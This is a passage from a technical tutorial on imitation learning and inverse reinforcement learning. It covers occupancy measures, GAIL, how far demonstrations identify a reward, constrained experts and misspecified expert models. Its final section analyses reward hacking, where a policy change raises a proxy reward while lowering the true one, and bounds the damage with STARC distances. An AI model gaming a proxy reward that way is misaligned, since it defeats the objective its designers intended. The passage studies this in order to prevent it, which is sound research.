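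At the other extreme, we don't know which state-action pairs are good, so we use one basis reward for each pair, equal to 1 on that pair and 0 elsewhere. The basis returns are then the entries of the occupancy measure. Since the imitator's and expert's occupancy measures both sum to 1, the imitator cannot exceed the expert in every entry. The best it can do is B = 0, which requires matching the expert's occupancy exactly (μ = μ_E).

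On a 48 × 48 grid with 2,304 basis rewards, the linear programme took 11 seconds to find a policy with at least 95% of the expert's return. The fastest version of the earlier iterative algorithm from *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) took 1,128 seconds. However, the iterative algorithm did better when the expert was poor. In a driving simulator with a fast but careless expert, the average return over randomly drawn true weights was 8.25 for the expert, 8.84 for the linear programme and 9.83 for the iterative algorithm. Syed and colleagues suggested that when several policies beat the expert, the linear programme does a poor job of selecting among them.

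### From reward inference to a discriminator

For a robot with hundreds of continuous measurements, a linear programme with one unknown per state-action pair is too large to solve. Ho and Ermon (2016) developed a method for such problems in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL). They started with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the expert's behaviour, and asked what policy results from optimising that reward.

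In terms of rewards instead of their costs, the inference step chooses R to minimise

max over μ of [ H(μ) + Σ μ(s,a)R(s,a) ] − Σ μ_E(s,a)R(s,a) + ψ(R)

Here H(μ) is the entropy of the policy's action choices, averaged over the states it visits, so it is larger for more random policies. The first term is the best score available under R, including this entropy bonus, and the second is the expert's return, which is subtracted. The aim is to find a reward under which the expert falls as little short of the best score as possible. The convex penalty ψ discourages rewards that merely fit the quirks of a small data set.

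The order of the minimum over R and the maximum over μ does not matter, because the polytope is convex, H is concave in μ and the return is linear in μ. Choosing R first for a fixed μ removes the reward from the problem, and what remains is to

minimise ψ*(μ_E − μ) − H(μ), where ψ*(x) = max over R of [ Σ x(s,a)R(s,a) − ψ(R) ].

Inferring a reward and then optimising it is therefore the same as bringing the imitator's occupancy measure close to the expert's, with ψ* as the measure of closeness. If ψ is constant, any mismatch makes ψ* infinite, so the occupancy measures must be equal. The inferred rewards are then the Lagrange multipliers for the constraints μ(s,a) = μ_E(s,a), in the sense of the previous section. (Which rewards explain an expert is the subject of the next one.)

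Exact matching is a poor goal with limited data, since it forbids every action that happens to be missing from the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon instead chose a ψ that allows any positive reward but heavily penalises rewards that give little to the expert's own actions. The resulting ψ* is, up to a constant, the best score a classifier can reach at telling the imitator's state-action pairs from the expert's. If D(s,a) is the classifier's probability that a pair came from the imitator, this score is

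max over D of Σ μ(s,a) log D(s,a) + Σ μ_E(s,a) log(1 − D(s,a))

For each pair, the best choice is D = μ/(μ + μ_E). Then D/(1−D) = μ/μ_E, so a well-trained classifier, or discriminator, estimates the ratio of the two occupancy measures from samples alone. Substituting this D gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between μ and μ_E, minus 2 log 2. The divergence is zero only when μ = μ_E. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation with several agents, still describes GAIL as minimising this divergence minus a multiple of the entropy.

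In each round of training, the imitator runs in the environment, the discriminator takes a step towards separating the imitator's behaviour from the expert's, and the policy takes a step towards a higher return under the reward −log D. For the guard and the imitator that never patrols, the ideal D is 1 for staying in either room, 1/3 for moving from room 1 and 0 for moving from room 2. The corresponding rewards are 0, 1.1 and infinity, though a neural network would give a large finite number instead of infinity. These rewards push the imitator towards moving, especially from room 2, which it has never done. Once the two occupancy measures match, D is 1/2 everywhere and the reward is constant, so the final discriminator contains no information about the purpose of the task.

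### What the 2016 experiments found

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. They trained the experts on the true reward, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives average total rewards for three of the tasks, with the number of demonstrations in brackets.

| Task | Random policy | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
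| Humanoid (80) | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |
| Ant (4) | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| HalfCheetah (25) | −282 | 4,463 | 3,719 | 502 | 4,840 |

Cloning trained on only 70% of each data set and used the rest to decide when to stop. It still did better than GAIL on Reacher, a simple arm-control task. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11 and GAIL scored −67, compared with −43 for a random policy and −4 for the expert. GAIL also needed a lot of interaction with the environment. On Humanoid it used 1,500 rounds of 50,000 state-action pairs, or 75 million in all, which Ho and Ermon described as comparable to what was needed to train the expert from the reward.

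### Sample needs in recent work

A 2025 survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, still divides methods that learn from states and actions into cloning and adversarial imitation, with much of the later adversarial work aimed at making GAIL more stable and more widely applicable. Theory has meanwhile clarified when the extra machinery pays off. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compared upper bounds on the number of demonstrations needed to come within ε of an expert who may randomise. Leaving out constants and minor factors, these are

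- cloning: σ² log|Π| / ε²
- their adversarial method: σ² log|𝓡| / ε²

where σ² is the variance of the expert's return and |Π| and |𝓡| are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards. Adversarial imitation thus has the advantage when the possible rewards are much simpler than the possible policies. The price is interaction with the environment, which the method uses to learn the transition probabilities. For a deterministic expert, cloning needs only about log|Π| / ε demonstrations, so it is a strong choice when practice is expensive or unsafe.

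Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with unlimited data, the entropy-regularised inference behind GAIL is equivalent to cloning with the logarithmic loss, if cloning is restricted to policies that are optimal for some reward in the class when the entropy bonus is included. With finite data, the equivalence still holds if transitions are deterministic, as in text generation, where the next state is the text so far plus the chosen word. In such settings, adversarial methods add the assumption about rewards to cloning but measure fit by the same standard.

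They also proved that for rewards linear in known features, the excess error with n demonstrations falls in proportion to 1/n, whereas earlier results for reward inference gave 1/√n. Halving the error bound therefore takes twice as many demonstrations instead of four times as many. The result holds even if no reward in the class explains the expert, but the error is then measured relative to the best policy the class can produce, which may be a poor imitation.

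### The reward class sets the distance

All these methods compare the imitator with the expert under the least favourable reward they consider. The assumed class of rewards therefore determines what counts as close:

| Rewards considered | Distance minimised |
|---|---|
| Any reward between −1 and 1 | Sum of absolute differences in occupancy |
| Weighted sums of features, weight vector of length at most 1 | Straight-line distance between feature expectations |
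| Weighted averages of basis rewards | Largest shortfall on any basis reward |
| Any positive reward, with GAIL's penalty | Jensen–Shannon divergence between occupancy measures |

If no reward in the class depends on some feature, differences in that feature don't affect the distance except where the feature is tied to others. This is how the guard's imitator could match the time spent in room 2 without ever patrolling. Feature matching may have done worse than random actions on Ant for the same reason, since Ho and Ermon warn that linear classes often fail unless someone has designed the features very carefully. When no reward in the class explains the expert, the inference step gives no warning and returns a reward under which the expert is least suboptimal, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour noted in their earlier work.

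*Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) deliberately considers only rewards that depend on the current and next state, so that an imitator can learn from recordings that do not show the expert's actions. The imitator matches how often the expert makes each transition between states. If two actions lead to the same next state but one wears out the motor, the imitator may pick either.

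A richer class leaves fewer such gaps but needs more demonstrations, as the log|𝓡| term in Li and colleagues' bound indicates. Choosing the features is still a form of reward specification, because the designer has to say which considerations might matter, even though they no longer have to say how much each one does.

### What the imitator inherits

Matching reproduces an expert's faults as closely as its skills. In one of Abbeel and Ng's demonstrations, a "nasty" driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. The expected value of the collision feature was 0.117 for the driver and 0.133 for the imitator, so the imitator collided slightly more. Restricting reward weights to be non-negative, as Syed and colleagues do, offers some protection, but only if the designer already knows that collisions are bad.

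The imitator also need not match the expert in anything the occupancy measure leaves out. If the expert is the cautious agent from the previous section, which waits one step before moving, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm may return an equal mixture of S and M, which has the same occupancy measure but makes half the runs expensive. Cloning can do better if its policies can depend on the time step. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues applies to the distribution of whole runs, so it also covers the chance of an expensive one.

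Finally, the target occupancy measure depends on the environment where the demonstrations took place. If the door out of room 1 starts to jam half the time, no policy can match the guard's original occupancy measure, because the flow constraints have changed. The reward of 1 per move would still describe the job, which is a reason to learn the reward and not only copy the behaviour.

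## Inferring the reward of an expert who obeys constraints

Inverse reinforcement learning can infer an expert's reward as a means of imitation, or as the goal itself when someone wants to predict or reproduce the expert's behaviour in conditions the demonstrations don't cover. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Rudolf Kalman asked as early as 1964 whether optimal policies reveal the coefficients of a quadratic cost. They also link the aim of predicting behaviour in new conditions to Robert Lucas's critique of economic models, which holds that patterns fitted to past behaviour break down when conditions change and people adjust.

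Each reward is a direction in the space of occupancy measures, so inferring the expert's reward means finding the directions in which the expert's point is the farthest of any in the occupancy polytope. There is almost always more than one such direction.

### The cone of compatible rewards

Write a reward for the two-state example as (a, b, c, d), in the order stay and move in state 1, then stay and move in state 2. The returns of S, M and C are a, (b+c)/2 and (2b+d)/3. An expert at M, who moves once and then settles in state 2, is therefore optimal exactly when

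(b+c)/2 ≥ a and (b+c)/2 ≥ (2b+d)/3.

As before, checking the corners is enough. The rewards that pass both tests form the normal cone at M, which is the set of directions in which no point of the polytope lies farther out than M. It is a cone because multiplying a compatible reward by a positive number, or adding two compatible rewards, gives another compatible reward.

The reward (0, 0, 1, 0), which gives 1 for staying in state 2, is in the cone. So is the zero reward, (0, 0, 0, 0), which passes both tests with equality and is consistent with any expert's behavior. Every reward that is pure potential shaping also passes both tests with equality. The usual early response, which Ng and Russell proposed in 2000, was to pick the reward that most clearly separates the expert from other policies. This gives a usable answer, but the extra criterion comes from the observer, not the data.

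The ranking of policies depends only on g = b + c − 2a and h = 2b + d − 3a, as the first section showed. The expert at M is optimal when g ≥ 0 and 3g ≥ 2h, which is a wedge in the plane of g and h. The wedges for S and C fill the rest of the plane. For an expert partway along an edge of the triangle, the wedge shrinks to the single ray on which the two ends of the edge tie. An expert inside the triangle is optimal only when g = h = 0, which makes every policy optimal. This is awkward for inferring rewards from people, who rarely act the same way every time.

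### What an expert's randomness reveals

The standard remedy is to assume that the expert maximises return plus β times the entropy term H(μ) from the previous section, with β > 0. The best policy then takes each action with probability proportional to exp(q(s,a)/β), where q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing optimally. Worse actions are less likely but always have positive probability. The action frequencies therefore show how strongly the expert prefers one action to another, whereas a deterministic expert's choices show only which action it prefers.

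Geometrically, the entropy term gets infinitely steep at the edges of the polytope, so the optimum always lies inside. There, the pull of the reward must exactly balance the pull of the entropy in every direction along the plane, and this fixes g and h. Cao and colleagues proved the general result. For any policy π that gives every action positive probability, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes π optimal with v as its value function:

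R(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s')

where the sum runs over next states s'. The last two terms are potential shaping with v as the potential. The behaviour therefore determines the reward up to potential shaping, and says nothing about v. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the action probabilities in each state sum to 1 and supply only n(k−1) numbers, which leaves n free. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues extended the result in 2022 to rewards that also depend on the next state, where S'-redistribution adds a further freedom.

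Suppose β = 1 and the expert moves out of state 1 with probability 3/4 and stays in state 2 with probability 3/4. If v is constant, the reward, shifted to start at 0, is (0, 1.1, 1.1, 0), where 1.1 is log 3. Another choice of v gives (0, 0, 2.2, 2.2). Both rewards have g = h = 2.2 and produce exactly this expert, but under the first the expert likes two particular actions, while under the second it simply likes being in state 2. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods tacitly assume a constant v, which treats the expert as short-sighted.

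The result depends specifically on entropy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with one state and two actions, where an occupancy measure μ is a pair of probabilities. The rewards are (0, 2), and a penalty of half the squared length of μ replaces the entropy term. The slope of this penalty stays finite as a probability approaches zero, so the expert always takes the second action, and any reward gap of 1 or more would produce the same behavior. Even with entropy, the data give no information about states the expert cannot reach. In later work on general state and action spaces, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that rewards are identifiable only up to shaping and changes on state-action pairs that the expert never visits.

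### What a binding limit hides

Now let the expert respect limits on expected cost. The 2023 theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describes all the rewards for which a given occupancy measure is optimal, provided the limits leave some room (Slater's condition). Each is a sum of four parts:

- the gradient of the regulariser at that occupancy measure, which for entropy is β log π(a|s) up to shaping
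- any potential shaping
- any non-negative multiple of each cost whose limit the expert exactly reaches
- minus any non-negative amount on each action the expert never takes.

With no regulariser and no limits, only shaping and the last part remain, and together they give the normal cone at M again. For example, (0, 0, 1, 0) is the shaping reward (1/2, 0, 1, 3/2) minus (1/2, 0, 0, 3/2), which is nonzero only on the two actions that M never takes. With an entropy regulariser, the expert takes every action, so the last part disappears.

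Only the third part is new. If a limit already stops the expert from doing more of something, making that thing more rewarding does not change the expert's behavior. Their one-state example shows how much of the reward this can hide. The true rewards of the two actions are (0, 2) and β = 1, so a free expert would take the second action with probability e²/(1+e²) ≈ 0.88. A limit caps this probability at 3/4, and the expert reaches the cap.

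An observer who doesn't know about the cap sees probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 and infers a reward gap of log(3/4) − log(1/4) = log 3 ≈ 1.10. The true gap is 2. The missing 0.90 is the multiplier on the cap, so the observer has recovered the penalised reward. That reward reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly while the cap is in place. If the cap is lifted, it predicts that the expert will take the higher-reward action with probability 0.75, but the actual probability would be 0.88. An observer who knows about the cap can infer only that the gap is at least 1.10, which is correct but less precise.

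The uninformed observer can even infer the opposite of the expert's preference, not just underestimate it. If the cap were 1/4, the expert would take the second action a quarter of the time, and the observer would infer a gap of −1.10 and conclude that the expert prefers the first action.

In the two-state example, the limit of 1/4 on the cost of moving out of state 1 put the best policy at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0), midway between S and M. This point lies on an edge, so an observer who overlooks the limit must conclude that the expert is indifferent between never leaving state 1 and settling in state 2. That conclusion rules out the true reward, (0, 0, 1, 0). An observer who knows the limit can choose any reward in the wedge g ≥ 0 and h ≤ 2g. This wedge is wider than the one at M and includes rewards such as (0, 0, 1, 1.8). Under that reward, the same policy is still best for the limited expert,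 but without the limit, moving at every step would return 0.6, compared with 0.5 for settling in state 2.

### Carrying a reward to new conditions

Suppose the door out of state 1 locks, so that moving from there never works. The expert with reward (0, 1.1, 1.1, 0) still tries to move with probability 3/4, because the attempt itself is rewarded. The expert with reward (0, 0, 2.2, 2.2) has no reason to prefer either action, so it tries to move half the time. In the original environment, no amount of data would have distinguished the two experts.

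Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this is unavoidable. With a regulariser that is steep at the edges, like entropy, the inferred rewards give the right behaviour for all cost limits and all nearby transition laws, however close, if and only if they match the true reward up to a constant. If there is more than one state and any reward is allowed, this condition always fails, because the set of shaping terms is larger than the set of constants.

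*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that after any change to the transition law, however slight, the rewards that fit the original behaviour include pairs that come arbitrarily close to ranking policies in opposite orders. The same happens if the discount factor changes, unless actions have no effect on where the agent goes. The shaping reward (0, −2, 2, 4) from the first section shows why. Adding or subtracting 100 times this table from a compatible reward has no effect in the original environment. But when moves out of state 1 fail half the time, the table outweighs the rest of the reward, and whether the agent should ever leave state 1 depends on whether the table was added or subtracted.

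An algorithm that prefers small rewards would not return a reward with such large values, so these theorems describe which rewards fit the data, not which ones algorithms usually return. But the preference for small rewards is again the observer's choice, and the locked-door example does not depend on large rewards.

A designer can remove the ambiguity by restricting the rewards under consideration. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the data determine the reward exactly if it is a weighted sum of known features and no combination of shaping terms and costs equals a nonzero reward of this kind. A designer who knows the transition law and the costs can check the second condition by computing the rank of a matrix. In the two-state example, rewards of the form (0, 0, w, w), which are nonzero only in state 2, satisfy this condition, and our random expert's behaviour gives w = 2.2. If the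 expert actually enjoys trying the handle, however, this answer is wrong, and the error cannot be detected from the original behaviour because the restricted class still fits it perfectly.

An experiment tested the idea on a grid of 36 cells with four actions, where a move reached its intended cell 90% of the time. The true reward was 0.5 in two cells and 0 elsewhere, and two constraints each limited the discounted time in a forbidden patch to 2%. One reward class had a feature for each of the 20 boundary cells and met the rank condition. The other had a feature for each of the 36 cells and could not meet the condition, because the costs were functions of the cell and so belonged to the class. The inference used the expert's exact occupancy measure. The table gives the sum of absolute differences in occupancy and the shortfall in regularised return under the true reward.

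| Inference | Occupancy error, limits kept | Occupancy error, limits lifted | Return shortfall, limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the limits, 20 features | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
| Knows the limits, 36 features | below 0.00001 | 0.021 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the limits, 20 features | 0.095 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits, 36 features | 0.0093 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

The last row is the most worrying. Ignoring the limits and fitting a flexible reward class reproduced the expert to within 1% while the limits held, but did worse than every other method once the limits were removed. A good fit under the original conditions therefore did not show that the reward would transfer. The experiment tests the theory under idealized conditions, since the expert followed the assumed model exactly and the observer knew which patches had limits.

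### Inferring the constraints instead

Sometimes the reward is known and the constraints have to be inferred. For example, a delivery company knows that its drivers want to arrive quickly, but not which streets they avoid. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour mention *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Malik and colleagues assume a known reward and learn only the constraints from demonstrations. The four-part description of compatible rewards also covers this case, with the cost as the unknown.

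In the one-state example, an observer who knows that the true gap is 2 and sees a gap of 1.10 can attribute the remaining 0.90 to a limit on the second action. The observer can determine only the product of the cost and the multiplier, so doubling both the cost and the limit while halving the multiplier fits equally well. The observer cannot detect a limit that the expert never reaches, since an expert who chooses the second action with probability 0.88 would behave the same under a cap of 0.9.

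With more than one state, the type of constraint can also be ambiguous. The expert at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0) with the known reward (0, 0, 1, 0) could be obeying a limit of 1/4 on moving out of state 1. It could also be obeying a limit of 1/4 on staying in state 2, although this point is then only one of several optima. If moves out of state 1 start to fail half the time, an expert with the first limit can spend at most 1/8 of the time in state 2, while one with the second can still spend 1/4. Constraints therefore have the same transfer problem as rewards, even when the reward is known.

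### When the model of the expert is wrong

An observer who overlooks a constraint is wrong about how the expert's reward leads to behaviour. Skalse and Abate study such mistakes in general. They call any rule that turns a reward into a policy a behavioural model, and ask which differences between the assumed and actual models still let the observer infer an acceptable reward. They consider three standard models: an expert who is exactly optimal, one who maximises return plus entropy, and a Boltzmann-rational expert, who picks actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their ordinary optimal values.

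If the observer needs the full ranking of policies, the entropy and Boltzmann models tolerate an error only in the strength of the randomness (β in the entropy model). If the observer needs only the optimal policies, the Boltzmann model works for any expert who, in each state, takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The model of a perfectly optimal expert tolerates no error in either case. None of the three models tolerates a wrong transition law, and none tolerates a wrong discount factor unless actions have no effect on the next state.

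Even the weaker condition can fail when a limit is binding. The stationary policy that keeps trying moves out of state 1 with probability only 1/3, although moving is the better action under the true reward, so an observer using the Boltzmann model would conclude that staying is better. The discount factor is a particular problem with human experts. Skalse and Abate note that behavioural research suggests people discount hyperbolically, which no single value of γ can describe.

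Small errors can matter too. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that for any continuous behavioural model, two experts can behave almost identically while their rewards rank policies in nearly opposite orders. The result assumes that the true reward could be any reward of some fixed size, measured before shaping is removed. Two rewards can then be full-sized even if both are almost pure shaping, one with a tiny preference for state 2 added and the other with a tiny preference against it. Experts with these rewards both act almost as if they had no preference. The problem is less severe for experts with strong preferences, so the theorem matters more to observers who want a guarantee covering every expert than to those watching someone with a clear goal.

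The obvious response is to model the expert better. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Learning the model and the reward together from the same behaviour is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a learner that looks for the simplest joint explanations will always find degenerate ones.

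### Watching the expert in several environments

If the observer sees how often the expert tries the handle of the locked door, the two rewards become distinguishable, and only a constant remains undetermined. Cao and colleagues proved that, in general, the reward can be determined up to a constant by observing the expert in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors in the same environment. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the ambiguity remains if non-constant shaping in each of the two environments can turn the reward into the same new table. Varying the limits on the expert also helps. In the one-state example, a single period of observation without the cap would reveal the gap of 2.

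Demonstrations are hard to obtain, so it matters which environments they come from. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where the expert demonstrates. For each available environment, they calculate how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to changes in the reward in each direction. After a warm-up that cycles through all the environments, the learner picks the one that would add the most information in the directions it knows least about. They prove that the worst shortfall across the available environments then falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. In other environments, any reward direction that the available ones leave undetermined adds an error that no amount of data removes.

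They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, gave each method 10 environments and 100 demonstrations to learn from, then tested it on 1,000 new environments. In the first set of 10, all pairs of environments differed by similar amounts. The second set mixed near-duplicates with outliers. The table shows the worst shortfall in regularised return, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
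|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| All environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward inference, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the evenly diverse set, nearly all of the gain came from using several environments, and choosing among them added little. Choosing mattered much more in the uneven set. In the bottom two rows, a reward inferred from a single environment transferred worse than a plain copy of the expert's actions, which counts against the usual case for reward inference. The warm-up, which the proof requires, slightly reduced performance in practice.

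In a second test with 100 random mazes, active choice without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often picked mazes with no route to any goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is worth more than another. The experts in all these tests had no cost limits, and the learner knew how randomly they acted.

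An observer who sees the expert in only one environment has to choose among the compatible rewards by convention. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) selects one by fixing the average reward in each state under a reference policy, then transfers it to one target environment. It shows that estimating the reward and solving the target problem together makes the result less sensitive to errors in the reward estimate. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead picks a least-squares representative and bounds the error in estimating it from finite data. Neither convention shows whether the expert likes the handle or the room. In our example, requiring the rewards of the two actions in each state to average zero would select a shifted version of (0, 1.1, 1.1, 0), and so lead the observer to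 predict that the expert will keep trying a locked door.

### Learning from several imperfect experts

The cone at M assumes a perfect expert. If the expert may fall short of the optimum by up to ε, the conditions loosen to

(b+c)/2 ≥ a − ε and (b+c)/2 ≥ (2b+d)/3 − ε.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write down such conditions for each of several experts and keep the rewards that satisfy them all. They require rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, because otherwise a designer could meet any tolerance by scaling down the reward. Adding an expert never enlarges the set of remaining rewards. They prove that this set can approach the set of rewards that suit the best policy even if no expert is near-optimal, as long as the experts together rule out the alternatives.

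Their test used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each expert knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. They scored the truly optimal policy under the learned reward and measured how far it fell short of the highest achievable score. As the number of experts rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method that pooled the demonstrations, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because most experts in the pool ignored any given portal. In a similar test with a small language model and five arithmetic tools, the learned model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the pooled method.

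The method needs an upper limit on each expert's shortfall. This limit is often unknown, so Kim and colleagues suggest tuning it. Trivial rewards are still a problem, because a constant reward satisfies every condition. They therefore choose the compatible reward under which the experts most outperform a deliberately poor baseline.

### Using all the compatible rewards

All these methods end by selecting one reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that there is usually no good reason to trust the selection, and keep the whole set of rewards compatible with the data. For a given use of the reward, such as planning in a new environment, they choose the action or policy with the smallest worst-case loss over this set. That loss also measures how uninformative the data are for that use. The choice can be too cautious,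 since the worst-case reward may be very unlikely, and the guarantee no longer holds if a wrong model of the expert leaves the true reward outside the set.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the decision. Suppose someone removes the cap in the one-state example, and an agent with no entropy bonus has to choose an action. If the cap was 3/4, every compatible gap is at least 1.10, so the second action is best under all of them and the worst-case loss is zero, even though the size of the gap is unknown. If the cap was 1/4, the compatible gaps start at −1.10, so either action could be wrong, and the designer would need to see more of the expert before removing the cap.

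## Comparing a proxy reward with the true reward

A reward that a designer writes by hand or infers from an expert will usually differ somewhat from the true reward. Potential shaping and positive rescaling do no harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that with almost any other difference, even a small one, some change of policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return, unless something limits the policies an agent can follow.

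### Hackable pairs

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, and unhackable if no such change exists. Unhackable rewards need not agree completely, since one may give equal returns to policies that get different returns under the other. A trivial reward, which gives every policy the same return, is unhackable with any other reward but useless as a proxy.

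Whether a proxy is hackable depends on which policies are available. In one of their examples, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because switching from the other two rooms to the attic raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 and lowers the true return from 2 to 1. A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable only if the robot must either clean a room or not. If it can also randomize, it can switch from cleaning just the kitchen to cleaning just the attic with probability 1/2, which raises the proxy return from 0 to 1/2 and lowers the true return from 1 to 1/2.

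The same thing happens in the two-state example. Let the true reward be (0, 0, 1, 1.2) and the proxy (0, 0, 1, 1.4), which slightly overvalues moving out of state 2.

| Occupancy measure | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.85M + 0.15S | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| C | 0.400 | 0.467 |
| S | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards rank the corners M, C, S in that order, so a designer who checked only the deterministic policies would find no problem with the proxy. But an agent that switches from the mixture in the second row to C gains proxy return and loses true return. The stationary policy that produces this mixture leaves state 1 with probability 0.74 and then stays in state 2. Any probability between 2/3 and 7/8 would give the same reversal.

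### The theorem over all stationary policies

With b for μ(2,stay) and c for μ(2,move), as in the first section, the true return is b + 1.2c and the proxy return is b + 1.4c. Occupancy measures with equal true return lie on a line, and those with equal proxy return lie on a line with a different slope. One line of each kind passes through any point inside the triangle, and the two lines divide the area around the point into four sectors. Both returns rise in one sector and fall in the opposite one. In each of the other two, one return rises and the other falls. For example, lowering b by 0.013 and raising c by 0.01 lowers the true return by 0.001 and raises the proxy return by 0.001. A change that moves the returns in opposite directions is possible from any interior point, because a small enough change in any direction stays inside the triangle.

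The argument fails only if the two lines coincide or one of the rewards is trivial. If the lines coincide, one return is a multiple of the other plus a constant. The pair is hackable if that multiple is negative, because every comparison is then reversed. Two non-trivial rewards are therefore unhackable over all stationary policies only if the multiple is positive, which means they rank every policy in the same order. The same proof works for more states and actions, with hyperplanes in place of lines.

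The proof also works for smaller sets of policies. If a policy takes every action with positive probability, small changes to its action probabilities can move its occupancy measure in any direction within the plane of the polytope. The theorem therefore applies to any set that contains such a policy and all policies sufficiently close to it. Skalse and colleagues point out that this includes the set of all nearly optimal policies and the set of all nearly deterministic ones, so assuming that training will end near the proxy's optimum doesn't avoid the theorem.

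The theorem does not measure how much true return can be lost. In the example, the worst change that does not lower the proxy return lowers the true return by 0.067, or 13% of the range between the best and worst policies. Among policies within 0.01 of the best proxy return, the largest such drop is only 0.02.

### Finite sets of policies

On a finite set, a proxy can differ more from the true reward without becoming hackable. Suppose only the corners S, M and C are available, and the proxy is the true reward with its last entry raised from 1.2. M scores higher than C under the proxy until that entry reaches 1.5, where both score 0.5. The proxy (0, 0, 1, 1.5) is therefore still unhackable with the true reward on this set. Above 1.5, C scores higher than M and the pair becomes hackable.

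Skalse and colleagues prove the general result in the same way. They continuously change the true reward into its negative, avoiding trivial rewards, and stop at the first tie. They assume only that two of the policies have different occupancy measures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition by also requiring that the occupancy measures do not all lie on one line. If S and M are the only choices, for instance, the reward must pass through a tie to reverse their order, and that tie makes the reward trivial.

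This result has limited use during training because an algorithm that gradually adjusts action probabilities does not stay within a small finite set of policies. It is more relevant to a designer choosing among a few finished policies.

### From ranking to distance

A yes-or-no test cannot distinguish a slightly wrong proxy from a terrible one. The angle between the parts of two rewards that are parallel to the polytope's plane measures how different the rewards are. Karwowski and colleagues call this the projected angle.

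For the true reward and proxy above, the parallel parts are (−0.32, 0.14, 0.22, −0.04) and (−0.34, 0.18, 0.14, 0.02). The angle between them is 15°, while the angle between the original reward vectors is only 4°. The reward vectors (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 2, 2) are 48° apart, but they differ only by shaping, so the angle between their parallel parts is zero. Comparing the original vectors would therefore wrongly suggest that the first pair is the safer one.

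The projected angle belongs to a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023 as STARC metrics, short for standardised reward comparison. Computing one takes three steps:

1. Replace each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping and S'-redistribution.
2. Divide the result by its size, unless it is zero.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

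The distance in the example is 0.27 when step 1 uses projection and steps 2 and 3 use ordinary length. On this scale, opposite rewards are 2 apart.

A short calculation shows why this distance limits the damage. Let r and r̃ be the standardised true and proxy rewards, d the distance between them, and μ₁ and μ₂ the occupancy measures before and after a change that does not lower the proxy return. Then Σ(μ₁ − μ₂)r̃ ≤ 0, so

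Σ(μ₁ − μ₂)r ≤ Σ(μ₁ − μ₂)(r − r̃) ≤ |μ₁ − μ₂| · d

where |μ₁ − μ₂| is the straight-line distance, at most 1.25 in the triangle. Multiplying by 0.415, the length of the true reward's parallel part, converts the result back to the original units. The loss is therefore at most 1.25 × 0.415 × 0.27 ≈ 0.14, about twice the actual worst case of 0.067.

The general bound for every STARC metric is

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d

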